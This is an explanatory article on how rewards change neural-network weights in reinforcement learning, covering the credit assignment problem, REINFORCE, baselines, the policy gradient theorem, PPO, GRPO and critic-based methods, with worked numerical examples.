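# How reward changes a neural network in reinforcement learning, and why credit assignment is imprecise

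## The network, the reward and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule scores the result with a number, and the training software changes the program to make whatever led to a high score more likely and whatever led to a low score less likely. Engineers use this method for programs that play games, control robots and answer questions in ordinary language. In most current work the program is a neural network, and the training software changes the numbers inside it, of which there may be billions.

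The score is a single number, but the behaviour behind it may run to thousands of steps. The credit assignment problem is working out what deserves credit for the score. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a longstanding challenge for the field, because learning programs have to associate actions with their long-term consequences.

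### Networks, gradients and backpropagation

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each point on a screen, or numbers that stand for words. The input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and usually applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative results with zero. Training changes the weights, which store whatever the network has learned.

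The last layer puts out one raw score, or logit, for each thing the network could do next. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so the software converts them into probabilities by a standard formula, the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all the options. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising one logit makes its option more likely and all the others less likely. Each option is called an action, and the network is called a policy because it gives a probability to each possible action in each situation.

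To improve a policy, the training software uses a gradient to determine which way to move each weight. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which some chosen quantity changes when that weight changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, suppose a network has one input, x = 2, and two layers with one weight each. The first layer computes h = w₁x and the second computes y = w₂h. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, h is 6 and the output y is 3. Raising w₂ by 0.01 increases the output by 0.06, while raising w₁ by the same amount increases it by only 0.01. The gradient of y is therefore 1 for w₁ and 6 for w₂.

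Backpropagation computes such a list for a real network. It starts at the output and works backwards. In the toy case, it first finds how fast y changes with h, which is 0.5, then multiplies that by how fast h changes with w₁, which is 2, to get 1. In a deep network, the calculation for each layer reuses the result from the layer after it, so computing a list of several billion entries takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

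In his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described how a machine could improve its parameters without a formula for its own success, by varying each one separately, observing how the outcome changes, and moving in the direction of steepest ascent. He thought it a great virtue of this "hill-climbing" that the effort grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, but a network with a billion weights would still need about a billion trials for every step. Backpropagation needs no trials, but it does need a formula for every operation between the weights and the quantity being optimized. In reinforcement learning that quantity is the reward, for which there is usually no formula.

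### The reinforcement learning loop

The network receives a description of the current situation and computes logits, which the software turns into probabilities. The software then uses those probabilities to draw one action at random. The action changes the situation, and the process repeats. An episode is one complete attempt, from the first action to the final reward. The reward is a number that scores what the policy did, and in many tasks it arrives only once, at the end. The software then changes the weights, so the next episode starts with a slightly different policy.

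Take a network that plays a simple video game of table tennis. The situation is the last few images on the screen, and the actions are to move the paddle up, move it down or hold it still. A game might last a thousand actions, after which the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. What matters for any one action is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it. Many methods give later rewards less weight:

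G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

In this formula, r_t is the reward that directly follows action t, and γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward that comes a hundred steps later is multiplied by about 0.37. If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end of the game, every action in a won game has a return of +1, including mistakes that nearly lost the game.

A language model that solves a mathematics problem fits the same description. An action is one token, a word or piece of a word, drawn from a vocabulary that may hold a hundred thousand. The situation is the problem plus every token produced so far. The episode is the whole response, including the working, and may run to several thousand tokens. At the end, a program compares the final answer with the known one, without checking the working, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

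In both examples the reward comes from outside the network, from the rules of the game or from the checker. Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of formulas, so it cannot pass through either of these or through the random draw of actions. The software instead applies backpropagation to the probability of the actions it drew, which does have a formula, and uses the reward to decide whether to push that probability up or down and how strongly. Learning also depends on the random draw, because a policy that took the same action every time would produce nothing to compare it with. Minsky's survey describes an early version of a related idea, a machine that jitters all its parameters at once and correlates each jitter with the resulting change in success. Reinforcement learning of the kind described here jitters the actions instead.

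In supervised learning, the other main way to train a network, the training data pair each input with the output that the network should have produced, such as a photograph with the word "cat", or the opening of a sentence with the token that a human writer put next. The software compares the network's probabilities with the right answer and uses backpropagation to make that answer more likely. Language models learn most of what they know this way, from very large collections of text, before any reward is used. *Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory page at the University of Wisconsin, explains that supervised learning gives feedback after every action and shows where the error lies, whereas a reward only measures how good the outcome was.

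### Minsky's question

Minsky's survey gave the credit assignment problem its classic statement, after starting with an easy case. A machine responds to a stimulus, and a trainer sends back a signal that strengthens or weakens its tendency to respond the same way again. The trainer needs to recognise success but doesn't need to know how to solve the problem. Suppose the machine must turn left or right, and the trainer wants it to turn right, which it does with probability p. Each reward for a right turn replaces p with qp + (1 − q), where q is a number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.9, a single reward moves p from 0.5 to 0.55, a tenth of the way to certainty. Each reward follows a single decision, so it is clear which decision should get the credit.

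A game of chess has a definite criterion of success, but a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each win or loss. "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Minsky asked. He quoted Allen Newell, a pioneer of chess programs, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone held enough information for a machine to learn anything at all in the time available. Newell's doubt was about quantity, so faster computers and many more games could in principle answer it. Minsky had a further worry about how to divide the credit. If a game involves a million decisions, each could receive a millionth of the credit. He allowed that this works when the parts that the machine reinforces are sufficiently independent of one another, but added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Where decisions build on other decisions, he expected learning in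 safely small steps to take an enormous amount of time.

Minsky's cautionary example was Friedberg's program, which tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. It generated a candidate, ran it and recorded whether it succeeded. Each success made the instructions in that candidate more likely to appear again in the same places. The system did learn to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took around a thousand times longer than chance. After a series of improvements, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, it was only a little worse than chance. Minsky thought the problem was that Friedberg's program credited instructions one at a time, when credit for a working program can only go to groups of instructions that do something together.

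Like Friedberg's instructions, the weights in a neural network work only in combination, but the analogy is limited. Friedberg's scheme kept a separate tally for each instruction, while each entry in a gradient depends on the current values of the other weights. In the toy network, the entry for w₁ was 1 only because w₂ was 0.5. Backpropagation therefore accounts for combinations in a way that the tallies could not, at least for small changes.

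Minsky proposed defining success in a richer and more local way, so that parts of a task earn their own credit, and training on problems of gradually increasing difficulty. The only alternatives he saw to this graded sequence were exploration on the scale of organic evolution and "advanced resources, given initially". A modern language model arguably has the latter, because it can already write passable mathematics before it receives its first reward. The reward then has to select among existing abilities, so Minsky's pessimism may apply less to language models.

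### Which tokens, and which weights

Researchers now divide Minsky's question in two. Temporal credit assignment means deciding which actions in an episode were responsible for the outcome, and later papers commonly cite Sutton's *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984) for the name. Structural credit assignment means deciding which parts of the network were responsible. Minsky did not separate the two, and his phrase about a multitude of decisions covers both, since his machines made choices both on the board and internally. As the Wisconsin page notes, a reward does not assign credit to any individual action or element of the system.

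The two questions are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a language model is given the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and it produces a 3,000-token response. It starts listing the numbers one by one, then abandons that approach. Next it finds 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5 and adds them to get 533. Later it corrects for counting the multiples of 15 twice by subtracting the 66 of them, and gets 467. This answer is correct, so the checker returns a reward of 1.

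All 3,000 tokens receive the same reward, although they didn't contribute equally to the correct answer. A human marker would credit the sentence about double counting, and perhaps the two divisions. The abandoned list was wasted effort, and much of the rest was punctuation and connecting phrases that would have been just as harmless in a wrong answer. If the software spreads the reward evenly, the false start becomes more likely along with the insight that led to the solution.

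Credit is harder to assign to weights than to tokens, because no human marker could judge which weights mattered. In an ordinary network, nearly all of the several billion weights help compute the logits of every token. Some must matter more than others for noticing an overlap between two sets, but the same weights may also be used for French grammar or for closing a bracket. Backpropagation gives each weight an entry in the gradient, which measures how sensitive the probability of the sampled tokens is to that weight. This is not quite the same as how far the weight was responsible for the answer being right. The two problems compound each other because each weight receives a single change that sums the contributions from all 3,000 tokens, mixing credit that went to the wrong tokens with credit that went to the right ones.

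All this assumes there was a success to learn from. Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, separates credit assignment, which is about using the experiences a learner has found, from exploration, which is about finding useful ones. If a hundred attempts at a problem all fail, the checker returns a hundred zeros and there is no credit to distribute. Minsky saw this difficulty too. He wrote that when the trainer can detect only a complete solution, the machine may face a landscape of flat plateaus, where small changes don't affect the score and so don't show which way to go.

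Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, made this complaint bluntly in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his example, a model makes a hundred or more attempts at a mathematics problem, and each is checked against the known answer. If three of 100 are right, training makes every token in those three more likely, including the tokens in mistaken steps. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute or more of work yields one final number, which the software applies to the whole attempt. He said a person who had found the solution would go back over it and work out which parts had gone well.

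In the same answer, Karpathy said that everything before reinforcement learning was much worse, and that it lets a model find solutions a human might never come up with. He objects that the reward carries little information and that training applies it to good and bad steps alike. That is a fair description of a single attempt under the simplest methods. It is less clear that the problem is as damaging over many attempts, because a useless step will often appear in failed attempts too, and training can then make it less likely.

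## How a reward becomes a change in the weights

Backpropagation cannot reach the weights from the reward itself, so the software backpropagates from the probability of the action it drew and multiplies the result by the reward. For example, a network faces a single situation and must choose among three actions. The logits are again 2, 1 and 0, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Action 3 earns a reward of 1, and the other two earn nothing, but the training software receives only the reward for the action it drew. The expected reward, or the average over many attempts, is 0.09, because the network picks action 3 about once in eleven attempts.

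### Why backpropagation stops at the action

To draw an action, the software can generate a random number between 0 and 1. It takes action 1 if the number is below 0.665, action 2 if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and action 3 if it is higher. Suppose the number is 0.5, so the software takes action 1, and the reward is 0. If one weight is raised so slightly that the probabilities shift only in the fourth decimal place, 0.5 still selects action 1 and the reward is still 0. The rate at which the reward changes with that weight is therefore zero, and the same is true of every other weight. A tiny change matters only if the random number falls on a boundary. The action then switches, the reward jumps, and no rate of change exists.

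A separate difficulty arises outside the network, where the training software can observe the reward an action earned but usually can't calculate what a slightly different action would have earned. A checker that compares two answers returns only 0 or 1, so the reward doesn't rise gradually as an answer gets closer to the right one. A robot's surroundings do respond smoothly to many of its movements, but the software rarely has the equations that describe this response.

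### The log-derivative identity

The expected reward, unlike the reward from any one attempt, varies smoothly with the weights. Write p_a for the probability of action a, R_a for its reward and J for the expected reward:

J = Σ_a p_a R_a

The weights affect the probabilities but not what each action earns. With ∇ standing for the gradient with respect to the weights, it follows that

∇J = Σ_a R_a ∇p_a

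This formula is correct but rarely usable, because it requires the reward of every possible action. That is manageable with three actions, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10^15,000 different responses of 3,000 tokens each. The checker scores only the few that the model writes.

A rule of elementary calculus gets round this. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p = p ∇ log p, and therefore

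∇J = Σ_a p_a R_a ∇ log p_a

Each term now carries the factor p_a, the probability that the policy draws action a. The sum is therefore an average over the policy's draws, and the software can estimate it by drawing one action, observing the reward R and computing R ∇ log p_a. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many draws equals the true gradient, although any single estimate may be far off. Since ∇ log p_a equals ∇p_a divided by p_a, the estimate compensates for how often each action is drawn. Action 3 is drawn in only one attempt in eleven, so each draw of it is weighted by eleven.

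Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of training rules on this identity and named it REINFORCE. The rule changes each weight w by

Δw = α (r − b) ∂ log p_a / ∂w

The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The reward is r, and b is a reference value that can be zero for now. The last factor is the weight's entry in the gradient of log p_a. Williams proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average change in the weights equals α times the gradient of the expected reward.

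For a softmax, the gradient of log p_a with respect to the logits takes a simple form. The entry for the action taken is 1 minus its probability, and the entry for every other action is minus its probability. If the software draws action 3, the direction is

(−0.665, −0.245, 0.910)

The reward is 1, so multiplying by it leaves this direction unchanged. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, the logits become 1.335, 0.755 and 0.910, and the probability of action 3 rises from 0.09 to about 0.30. If the software draws action 2 instead, the direction is (−0.665, 0.755, −0.090), but the reward is 0, so the logits don't change. About ten in eleven attempts receive no reward and leave the logits unchanged.

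Williams showed that when there are only two options, REINFORCE with no baseline and a suitable learning rate changes the probability p of an option by α r (y − p), where y is 1 if the software took that option and 0 if it didn't. This is the same as Minsky's 1961 rule for the machine that turns left or right. With α set to 0.1, one rewarded turn moves p from 0.5 to 0.55, as it did with Minsky's q set to 0.9.

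### Baselines and advantages

A failed attempt can also produce an update if the software subtracts a reference value, called the baseline, from each reward. The result is called the advantage. In the example, a natural baseline is the expected reward, 0.09. Action 3 then has an advantage of 0.91, and each of the other actions has an advantage of −0.09.

Suppose the software draws action 2 again. Multiplying its direction by −0.09 gives an update of

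(0.060, −0.068, 0.008)

The logit of action 2 correctly falls. But the logit of action 1, which is just as worthless, rises more than seven times as much as the logit of action 3. With a learning rate of 1, the probability of action 1 rises from 0.665 to 0.689, while the probability of action 3 falls from 0.0900 to 0.0885 despite its higher logit. This happens because the update lowers the logit of the action that did worse than expected and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable of them gains most. The updates favour action 3 only on average over many draws.

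It may seem suspicious that subtracting a number from every reward leaves that average alone, but the proof is short. The baseline adds −b ∇ log p_a to each update. Averaged over the policy's draws, this comes to

−b Σ_a p_a ∇ log p_a = −b Σ_a ∇p_a = −b ∇(Σ_a p_a) = −b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For the first logit in the example, the contributions to the average gradient cancel. Action 1 has probability 0.665 and gives this logit a gradient of +0.335, which contributes +0.223. The other two actions have a combined probability of 0.335 and each gives it a gradient of −0.665, so together they contribute −0.223.

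The proof takes b outside the sum, so b must not depend on which action the software drew. If b were the reward just received, every advantage would be zero and the network would learn nothing. However, *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) showed that the baseline can be any function of the situation, and that the choice of function can greatly affect how much the estimates vary.

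Adding 100 to every reward in the example, so that the actions earn 100, 100 and 101, changes neither the best action nor the true gradient. Without a baseline, though, drawing action 1 now moves the logits along (33.5, −24.5, −9.0). Every draw produces a large push towards the action drawn, and learning depends on these pushes nearly cancelling over a very large number of attempts. A baseline of 100.09 restores the small updates from before.

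Williams described a case where a baseline affects the outcome of learning as well as its speed. A unit chooses between two outputs that both earn positive rewards, one higher than the other. With no baseline, whichever output the unit chooses becomes more likely, so the unit performs a kind of random walk that leans towards the better output but can settle permanently on the worse one. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, every update favours the better output. This is guaranteed only with two options, because making one less likely then makes the other more likely. With three, an update can favour the wrong one, as the draw of action 2 showed.

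Williams's theory gave no basis for choosing among baselines, so he relied on simulations, which clearly favoured one that adapts. A common adaptive baseline is a running average of recent rewards. He also reported work by Dayan on the baseline that minimizes the variance of the weight changes. This baseline differs from the average reward and is harder to estimate, and in Dayan's simulations learning with it seemed only slightly faster.

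A more ambitious option is to train a second function, the critic, to predict the return for each situation. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the policy's expected return from situation s, and Q(s, a) is its expected return after taking action a there. If a tennis-playing network is about to lose whatever it does, this baseline keeps the loss from counting heavily against its last move.

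### From the logits to the weights

So far the updates have applied to logits, but the software can change only weights. Call the output, or activity, of unit j in the layer before the logits h_j, and the weight from that unit to logit i w_ij. Raising w_ij by a small amount raises the logit by h_j times that amount, so the rule becomes

Δw_ij = α × advantage × (logit error)_i × h_j

The logit error is the vector from the example, with 1 − p_i for the action taken and −p_i for the others. Suppose unit A has an activity of 2 and unit B an activity of 0. The software draws action 3, the reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no baseline. The weight from A to logit 3 rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.910 × 2, or 0.182, and the weight from A to logit 1 falls by 0.133. The weights from B don't change, because B's activity was 0 and so they had no effect on the logits. Williams derived a rule of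 the same form for units that output 0 or 1. In that rule, the unit's output minus its probability of outputting 1 replaces the logit error.

Backpropagation extends the calculation to weights in earlier layers. Suppose A feeds logit 1 with a weight of +1, logit 3 with a weight of −1, and logit 2 not at all. A small rise in A's activity then changes the log-probability of action 3 at a rate of (−0.665 × 1) + (0.910 × −1), or −1.575, so more activity in A here would have made the successful action less likely. For each weight that feeds A, backpropagation multiplies −1.575 by A's sensitivity to its input and by the activity on that connection to get the weight's entry in the gradient. It repeats this layer by layer until every weight has an entry.

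Backpropagation computes a direction in weight space, with an entry for each of perhaps several billion weights. This direction depends only on the network, the situation and the action drawn. The reward multiplies the whole direction by a single number, so it can change the length of the step or reverse it, but it can't change how the step is divided among the weights. If action 3 had earned −1, every weight would have changed by the same amount in the opposite direction.

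In Williams's original setting, networks could contain random units throughout. The learning rule compared each unit's own variations with the reward, without taking account of the units it was connected to. Williams then showed that randomness in the output units alone is enough for exploration, and that backpropagation can handle the rest of the network, where the effect of one unit on another is predictable. Present-day policy networks mostly follow this arrangement. They compute their logits deterministically, and the software then samples an action at random.

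### From one action to a whole episode

An episode contains many draws, and the policy's probabilities are only part of what determines how it unfolds. The probability of a particular episode is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and by the probability that the world responds as it did. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, an online guide to the method for language models, goes through the consequence: the terms for the starting situation and the world's responses do not contain the weights, so their gradients are zero. What remains is

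∇J = average of R × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where R is the reward for the episode and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to action a_t in situation s_t. The software needs no model of the game or of the opponent. It adds up the directions for all the actions it drew and multiplies the total by the reward.

Williams proved that this episodic version also follows the gradient on average, and he pointed out a convenient way to run it. The software keeps a running total for each weight and adds the weight's entry to it after every action. None of these additions depends on the reward. At the end of a thousand-step game of table tennis, the totals already contain the complete direction, and the software multiplies them all by +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

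For a language model, the next situation is the text so far plus the new token. Wolfe notes that one can treat each token as an action, or the whole response as a single action with a single reward. Plain REINFORCE gives the same update either way. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its log probability is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log probabilities. The choice does affect the update when a method gives different tokens different baselines or limits the change in each token's probability separately.

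Sutton and colleagues put the general result in the form now known as the policy gradient theorem:

∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits situation s, with later visits counting for less if later rewards do. Changing the weights can change d(s), since a network that starts moving its paddle up more often will meet different balls later in the rally. The theorem shows that the gradient formula doesn't need a term for the rate of this change, which would require knowledge of how the game works to compute.

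Their proof begins with the value of a situation, which is the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. A change in the weights affects this value by changing the probabilities of the actions available now and the value of the next situation. The value of the next situation depends on the weights in the same two ways. Repeating this expansion step by step pushes the second effect further into the future until nothing is left of it. The direct effects on the action probabilities in every situation remain, each weighted by how often the policy reaches that situation. The result still accounts for an action's effect on later situations, because Q(s, a) includes everything that follows from the action.

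In practice nobody knows Q(s, a). Using the return that actually followed the action gives REINFORCE again. Sutton and colleagues showed that a critic's estimate can replace Q(s, a) without biasing the gradient, under a rather strict condition. The critic must have settled at a best fit to the returns, and its output must change with its own weights in the same way as the policy's log-probabilities change with the policy's weights. The critic's remaining errors then cancel out of the gradient exactly. A separate deep network generally doesn't satisfy this condition, so a modern critic usually introduces some systematic error but gives estimates that vary less. Critics are also useful in tasks where the reward arrives long after the action.

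### What PPO and GRPO keep

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of episodes for one update and then discards it, since the identity holds only for actions drawn from the current policy. Generating episodes is expensive, so most practical methods take several steps on each batch. Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), does this by replacing the log-probability with a ratio:

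ρ_t = π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

The denominator is the probability that the action had when the software drew it, and the numerator is its probability under the weights as they are now. PPO then adjusts the weights to raise the average of

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where A_t is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

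PPO's objective closely resembles REINFORCE. The gradient of the ratio ρ_t is ρ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t). Before the first step on a batch, the new and old policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so the gradient of PPO's objective is the average of A_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t). *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) likewise describes the method, with the unclipped objective, as starting in the policy-gradient direction. As in REINFORCE, the advantage is a single number that multiplies a direction computed by backpropagation.

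The clipping, which is meant to discourage large policy changes from a single batch, takes effect on later steps. If the software drew action 3 in the running example, the advantage is positive and PPO raises the action's probability from 0.09. Once the probability passes 0.108, which is 1.2 times the old value, this term stops contributing to the gradient. If the software drew action 2, PPO lowers the probability from 0.245, and the term stops contributing once the probability falls below 0.196. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided, so if updates for other actions have moved a probability the wrong way, the term keeps its full gradient and can bring the probability back.

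PPO normally gets its advantages from a critic, which for a language model can mean holding another network of similar size in memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, does without one. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

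If two of eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The total upward push, 2 × 1.73, equals the total downward push, 6 × 0.58. As *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) explains for 0-or-1 rewards, the advantage depends only on the fraction of correct responses in the group and is the same for every token of a response. Every token in a correct response of 3,000 tokens would therefore have an advantage of 1.73.

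| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none to reinforce, or 0 | 0, or none to discourage |

The update therefore pushes strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. If all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

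Strictly speaking, the group's mean is not a valid baseline, because it includes the reward of the response being assessed. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) compares GRPO with a variant that avoids this by comparing each response's reward with the average of the others. In the group of eight, a correct response would then have an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or 0.857, and a wrong one −2/7, or −0.286. Multiplying both by 7/8 gives 0.75 and −0.25, GRPO's values before it divides by the standard deviation, so including the response in its own baseline only shrinks every update by an eighth.

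Dividing by the standard deviation has larger effects. With rewards of 0 or 1, the average update for a problem still points towards a higher pass rate, but its size changes. For large groups, the division multiplies the update by about 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the pass rate. This factor is 2 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts, so very hard and very easy problems have more weight in training than they would under plain REINFORCE. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists the handling of such problems as one of the trade-offs in how GRPO computes advantages. He also observes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with the others in its group.

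GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped formula, one term per token. The complete objective, as *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) writes it, is the average over prompts and groups of

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min( ρ_i,t A_i , clip(ρ_i,t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β KL }

G is the number of responses in the group and |o_i| is the length of response i in tokens. KL measures how far the current policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. The penalty has its own gradient, which does not come from the reward.

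The factor 1/|o_i| gives every response the same total weight, so a token in a 3,000-token response gets a third of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response with the same advantage. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement learning libraries now divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives every token equal weight and is fairer when responses are long.

### When a slope does flow back

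Some methods send a full gradient from an estimate of the reward back into the policy. They work when the action is a quantity that can vary smoothly, such as the force a motor applies. These methods train a critic, a neural network that predicts the return from a situation and an action. Every step from the action to the predicted return has a formula, so backpropagation can pass through the critic to the action and on into the policy's weights.

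The idea is older than deep learning. Williams cites work by Munro from 1987 on backpropagating through a learned model of the reward, and reports that Schmidhuber and Huber had some success with a similar approach in control tasks in 1990. A widely used modern version is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, or DDPG. Its policy outputs an action directly, a = μ(s), with no probabilities involved, and during training the software adds random noise to the action so as to explore. The gradient for the policy is the average of

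∇_a Q(s, a) × ∇μ(s)

The first factor is the slope of the critic's prediction with respect to the action, and the second is the effect of the policy's weights on the action.

Suppose a robot applies a force a to a joint, the best force is 2, and the reward is −(a − 2)². The policy currently outputs 1.5, which earns −0.25. We can't tell from that reward alone whether the force was too strong or too weak. A REINFORCE-style method would have to try variations such as 1.4 and 1.6, get rewards of −0.36 and −0.16, and shift towards the better one. An accurate critic has a slope of +1 at 1.5, so we know without trying variations that more force is better. For a robot with twenty joints, one pass through the critic would give twenty such slopes, while a REINFORCE-style update would apply a single advantage to all the joints.

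The critic's slopes can be wrong, however, because it learns from the same rewards as any other method and is trained only to predict values accurately. Suppose the critic has learned the true curve plus a fine ripple, 0.01 × sin(300a). Its predictions are never off by more than 0.01, yet its slope can be off by as much as 3. At a force of 1.5, the critic's slope could be anywhere between −2 and 4, depending on where the ripple falls, and a negative slope would send the policy the wrong way. A real critic's error won't have such a regular shape, but a close fit to the returns still doesn't guarantee that the slopes will move the policy in the right direction. The policy also moves towards whatever the critic rates highly, including actions that it overrates because the robot has seldom tried them.

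Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC, extends the method to policies that choose their actions at random. It depends on a device that Williams had described for random units whose outputs follow a bell curve. The network computes a mean m and a spread σ, the software draws a standard random number z, and the action is

y = m + σz

Once the software has drawn z, it can hold z fixed and treat the action as an ordinary function of m and σ. The action changes at a rate of 1 with the mean m and at a rate of z with the spread σ, so backpropagation can pass through the draw. SAC also squashes the action to keep it within the robot's limits and adds a bonus for keeping the policy random, but backpropagation still runs from the critic through the action to the policy's weights.

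Williams noted that this works only if the output is a differentiable function of the network's parameters and a separate source of randomness. For a unit that outputs either 0 or 1, he found that the slope of the reward with respect to the output need not have any particular relation to the slope of the expected reward with respect to the probability of outputting 1. Tokens pose the same problem, because there are no intermediate values between one token and another over which to measure a slope. The problem remains even when a neural network trained on human preferences scores the response. That network is differentiable, so the gradient could pass back through it to the text, but not through the random sampling that produced the text.

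A critic could instead estimate the return for every possible next token, which would let the software compute the inner sum of the policy gradient theorem without sampling tokens. That would require reliable estimates for roughly a hundred thousand tokens at each position, nearly all of which the policy never tries. PPO and GRPO avoid this problem by scoring only the tokens the model wrote.

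## What a label tells the network that a reward does not

PPO and GRPO learn only from actions that the policy happened to take. A label names the right action even if the policy would almost never have taken it. Suppose someone labels the three-action situation from the previous section "action 3". Supervised learning then moves the logits in the same direction as REINFORCE does after it draws action 3 and receives a reward of 1:

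(−0.665, −0.245, 0.910)

But the label produces this update every time the network meets the situation, while the reward produces it only in the one attempt in eleven that draws action 3. Over many attempts, the average update from the reward is

0.090 × (−0.665, −0.245, 0.910) = (−0.060, −0.022, 0.082)

A baseline would change the individual updates but not this average.

### The factor p

If a correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is simply the pass rate p. Reinforcement learning therefore follows the gradient of p, while supervised learning follows the gradient of log p. The identity behind REINFORCE relates the two:

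∇p = p ∇ log p

At a pass rate of 0.09, the gradient from the reward is eleven times smaller than the gradient from the label. An untrained language model gives any particular token a probability of around 1/100,000, so the gradient from the reward is about 100,000 times smaller.

The gap also compounds, because a policy that improves slowly keeps its small gradient for longer. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable logit that decides between a right and a wrong action, and it is trained by following the exact gradient in very small steps. If training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, raising the pass rate from 1/100,000 to 1/2 takes about 12.5 units of time with labels and about 100,000 with rewards. In general, if p is the starting pass rate, the time grows with the logarithm of 1/p with labels and in proportion to 1/p with rewards. This calculation leaves out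 sampling noise, which would widen the gap.

A larger learning rate could make up the difference for a single problem, but training sets mix problems of very different difficulty. A learning rate large enough for a problem with a pass rate of 1/100,000 would wreck the policy as soon as training reached a problem the policy solves half the time.

For a language model that writes out its working, the right label is less obvious. In the counting problem from the first section, the answer key contains only the number 467. Training the model to output "467" straight after the question would teach it to skip the working. To use the key properly, the software would have to raise the logarithm of the total probability of all responses that end in 467, and there are too many to add up. The usual alternative is a demonstration, a complete worked solution from a person or another model. A demonstration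 of 3,000 tokens supplies 3,000 labels, one per token. Training on it avoids the factor p, but it raises the probability of one particular solution, including its wording, and someone has to write that solution.

### When the rewards barely vary

A low pass rate is one case of a more general difficulty, which Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that, for any prompt x,

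‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 L c σ^(2/3)

Here V(x) is the expected reward and ‖∇V(x)‖ is the length of its gradient. L is the length of the response in tokens, c measures how much the logits change with the weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's responses to that prompt. As σ approaches zero, so does the gradient, whatever the expected reward is. If a model earns 0.7 on nearly every response, the gradient does almost nothing to make a rare response that would earn 1 more likely.

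The policy gradient can nearly vanish when most responses earn about the same reward, because those responses have advantages near zero. An exceptional response has a large advantage, but its contribution to the average is weighted by its low probability. In supervised learning, the gradient need not vanish until the model has nearly learned the label.

To see how often this happens, Razin and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards that barely varied. One was NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages. The original model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all of its responses got the same low reward. Prompts whose rewards initially varied little improved less under PPO. In NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial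 standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised learning.

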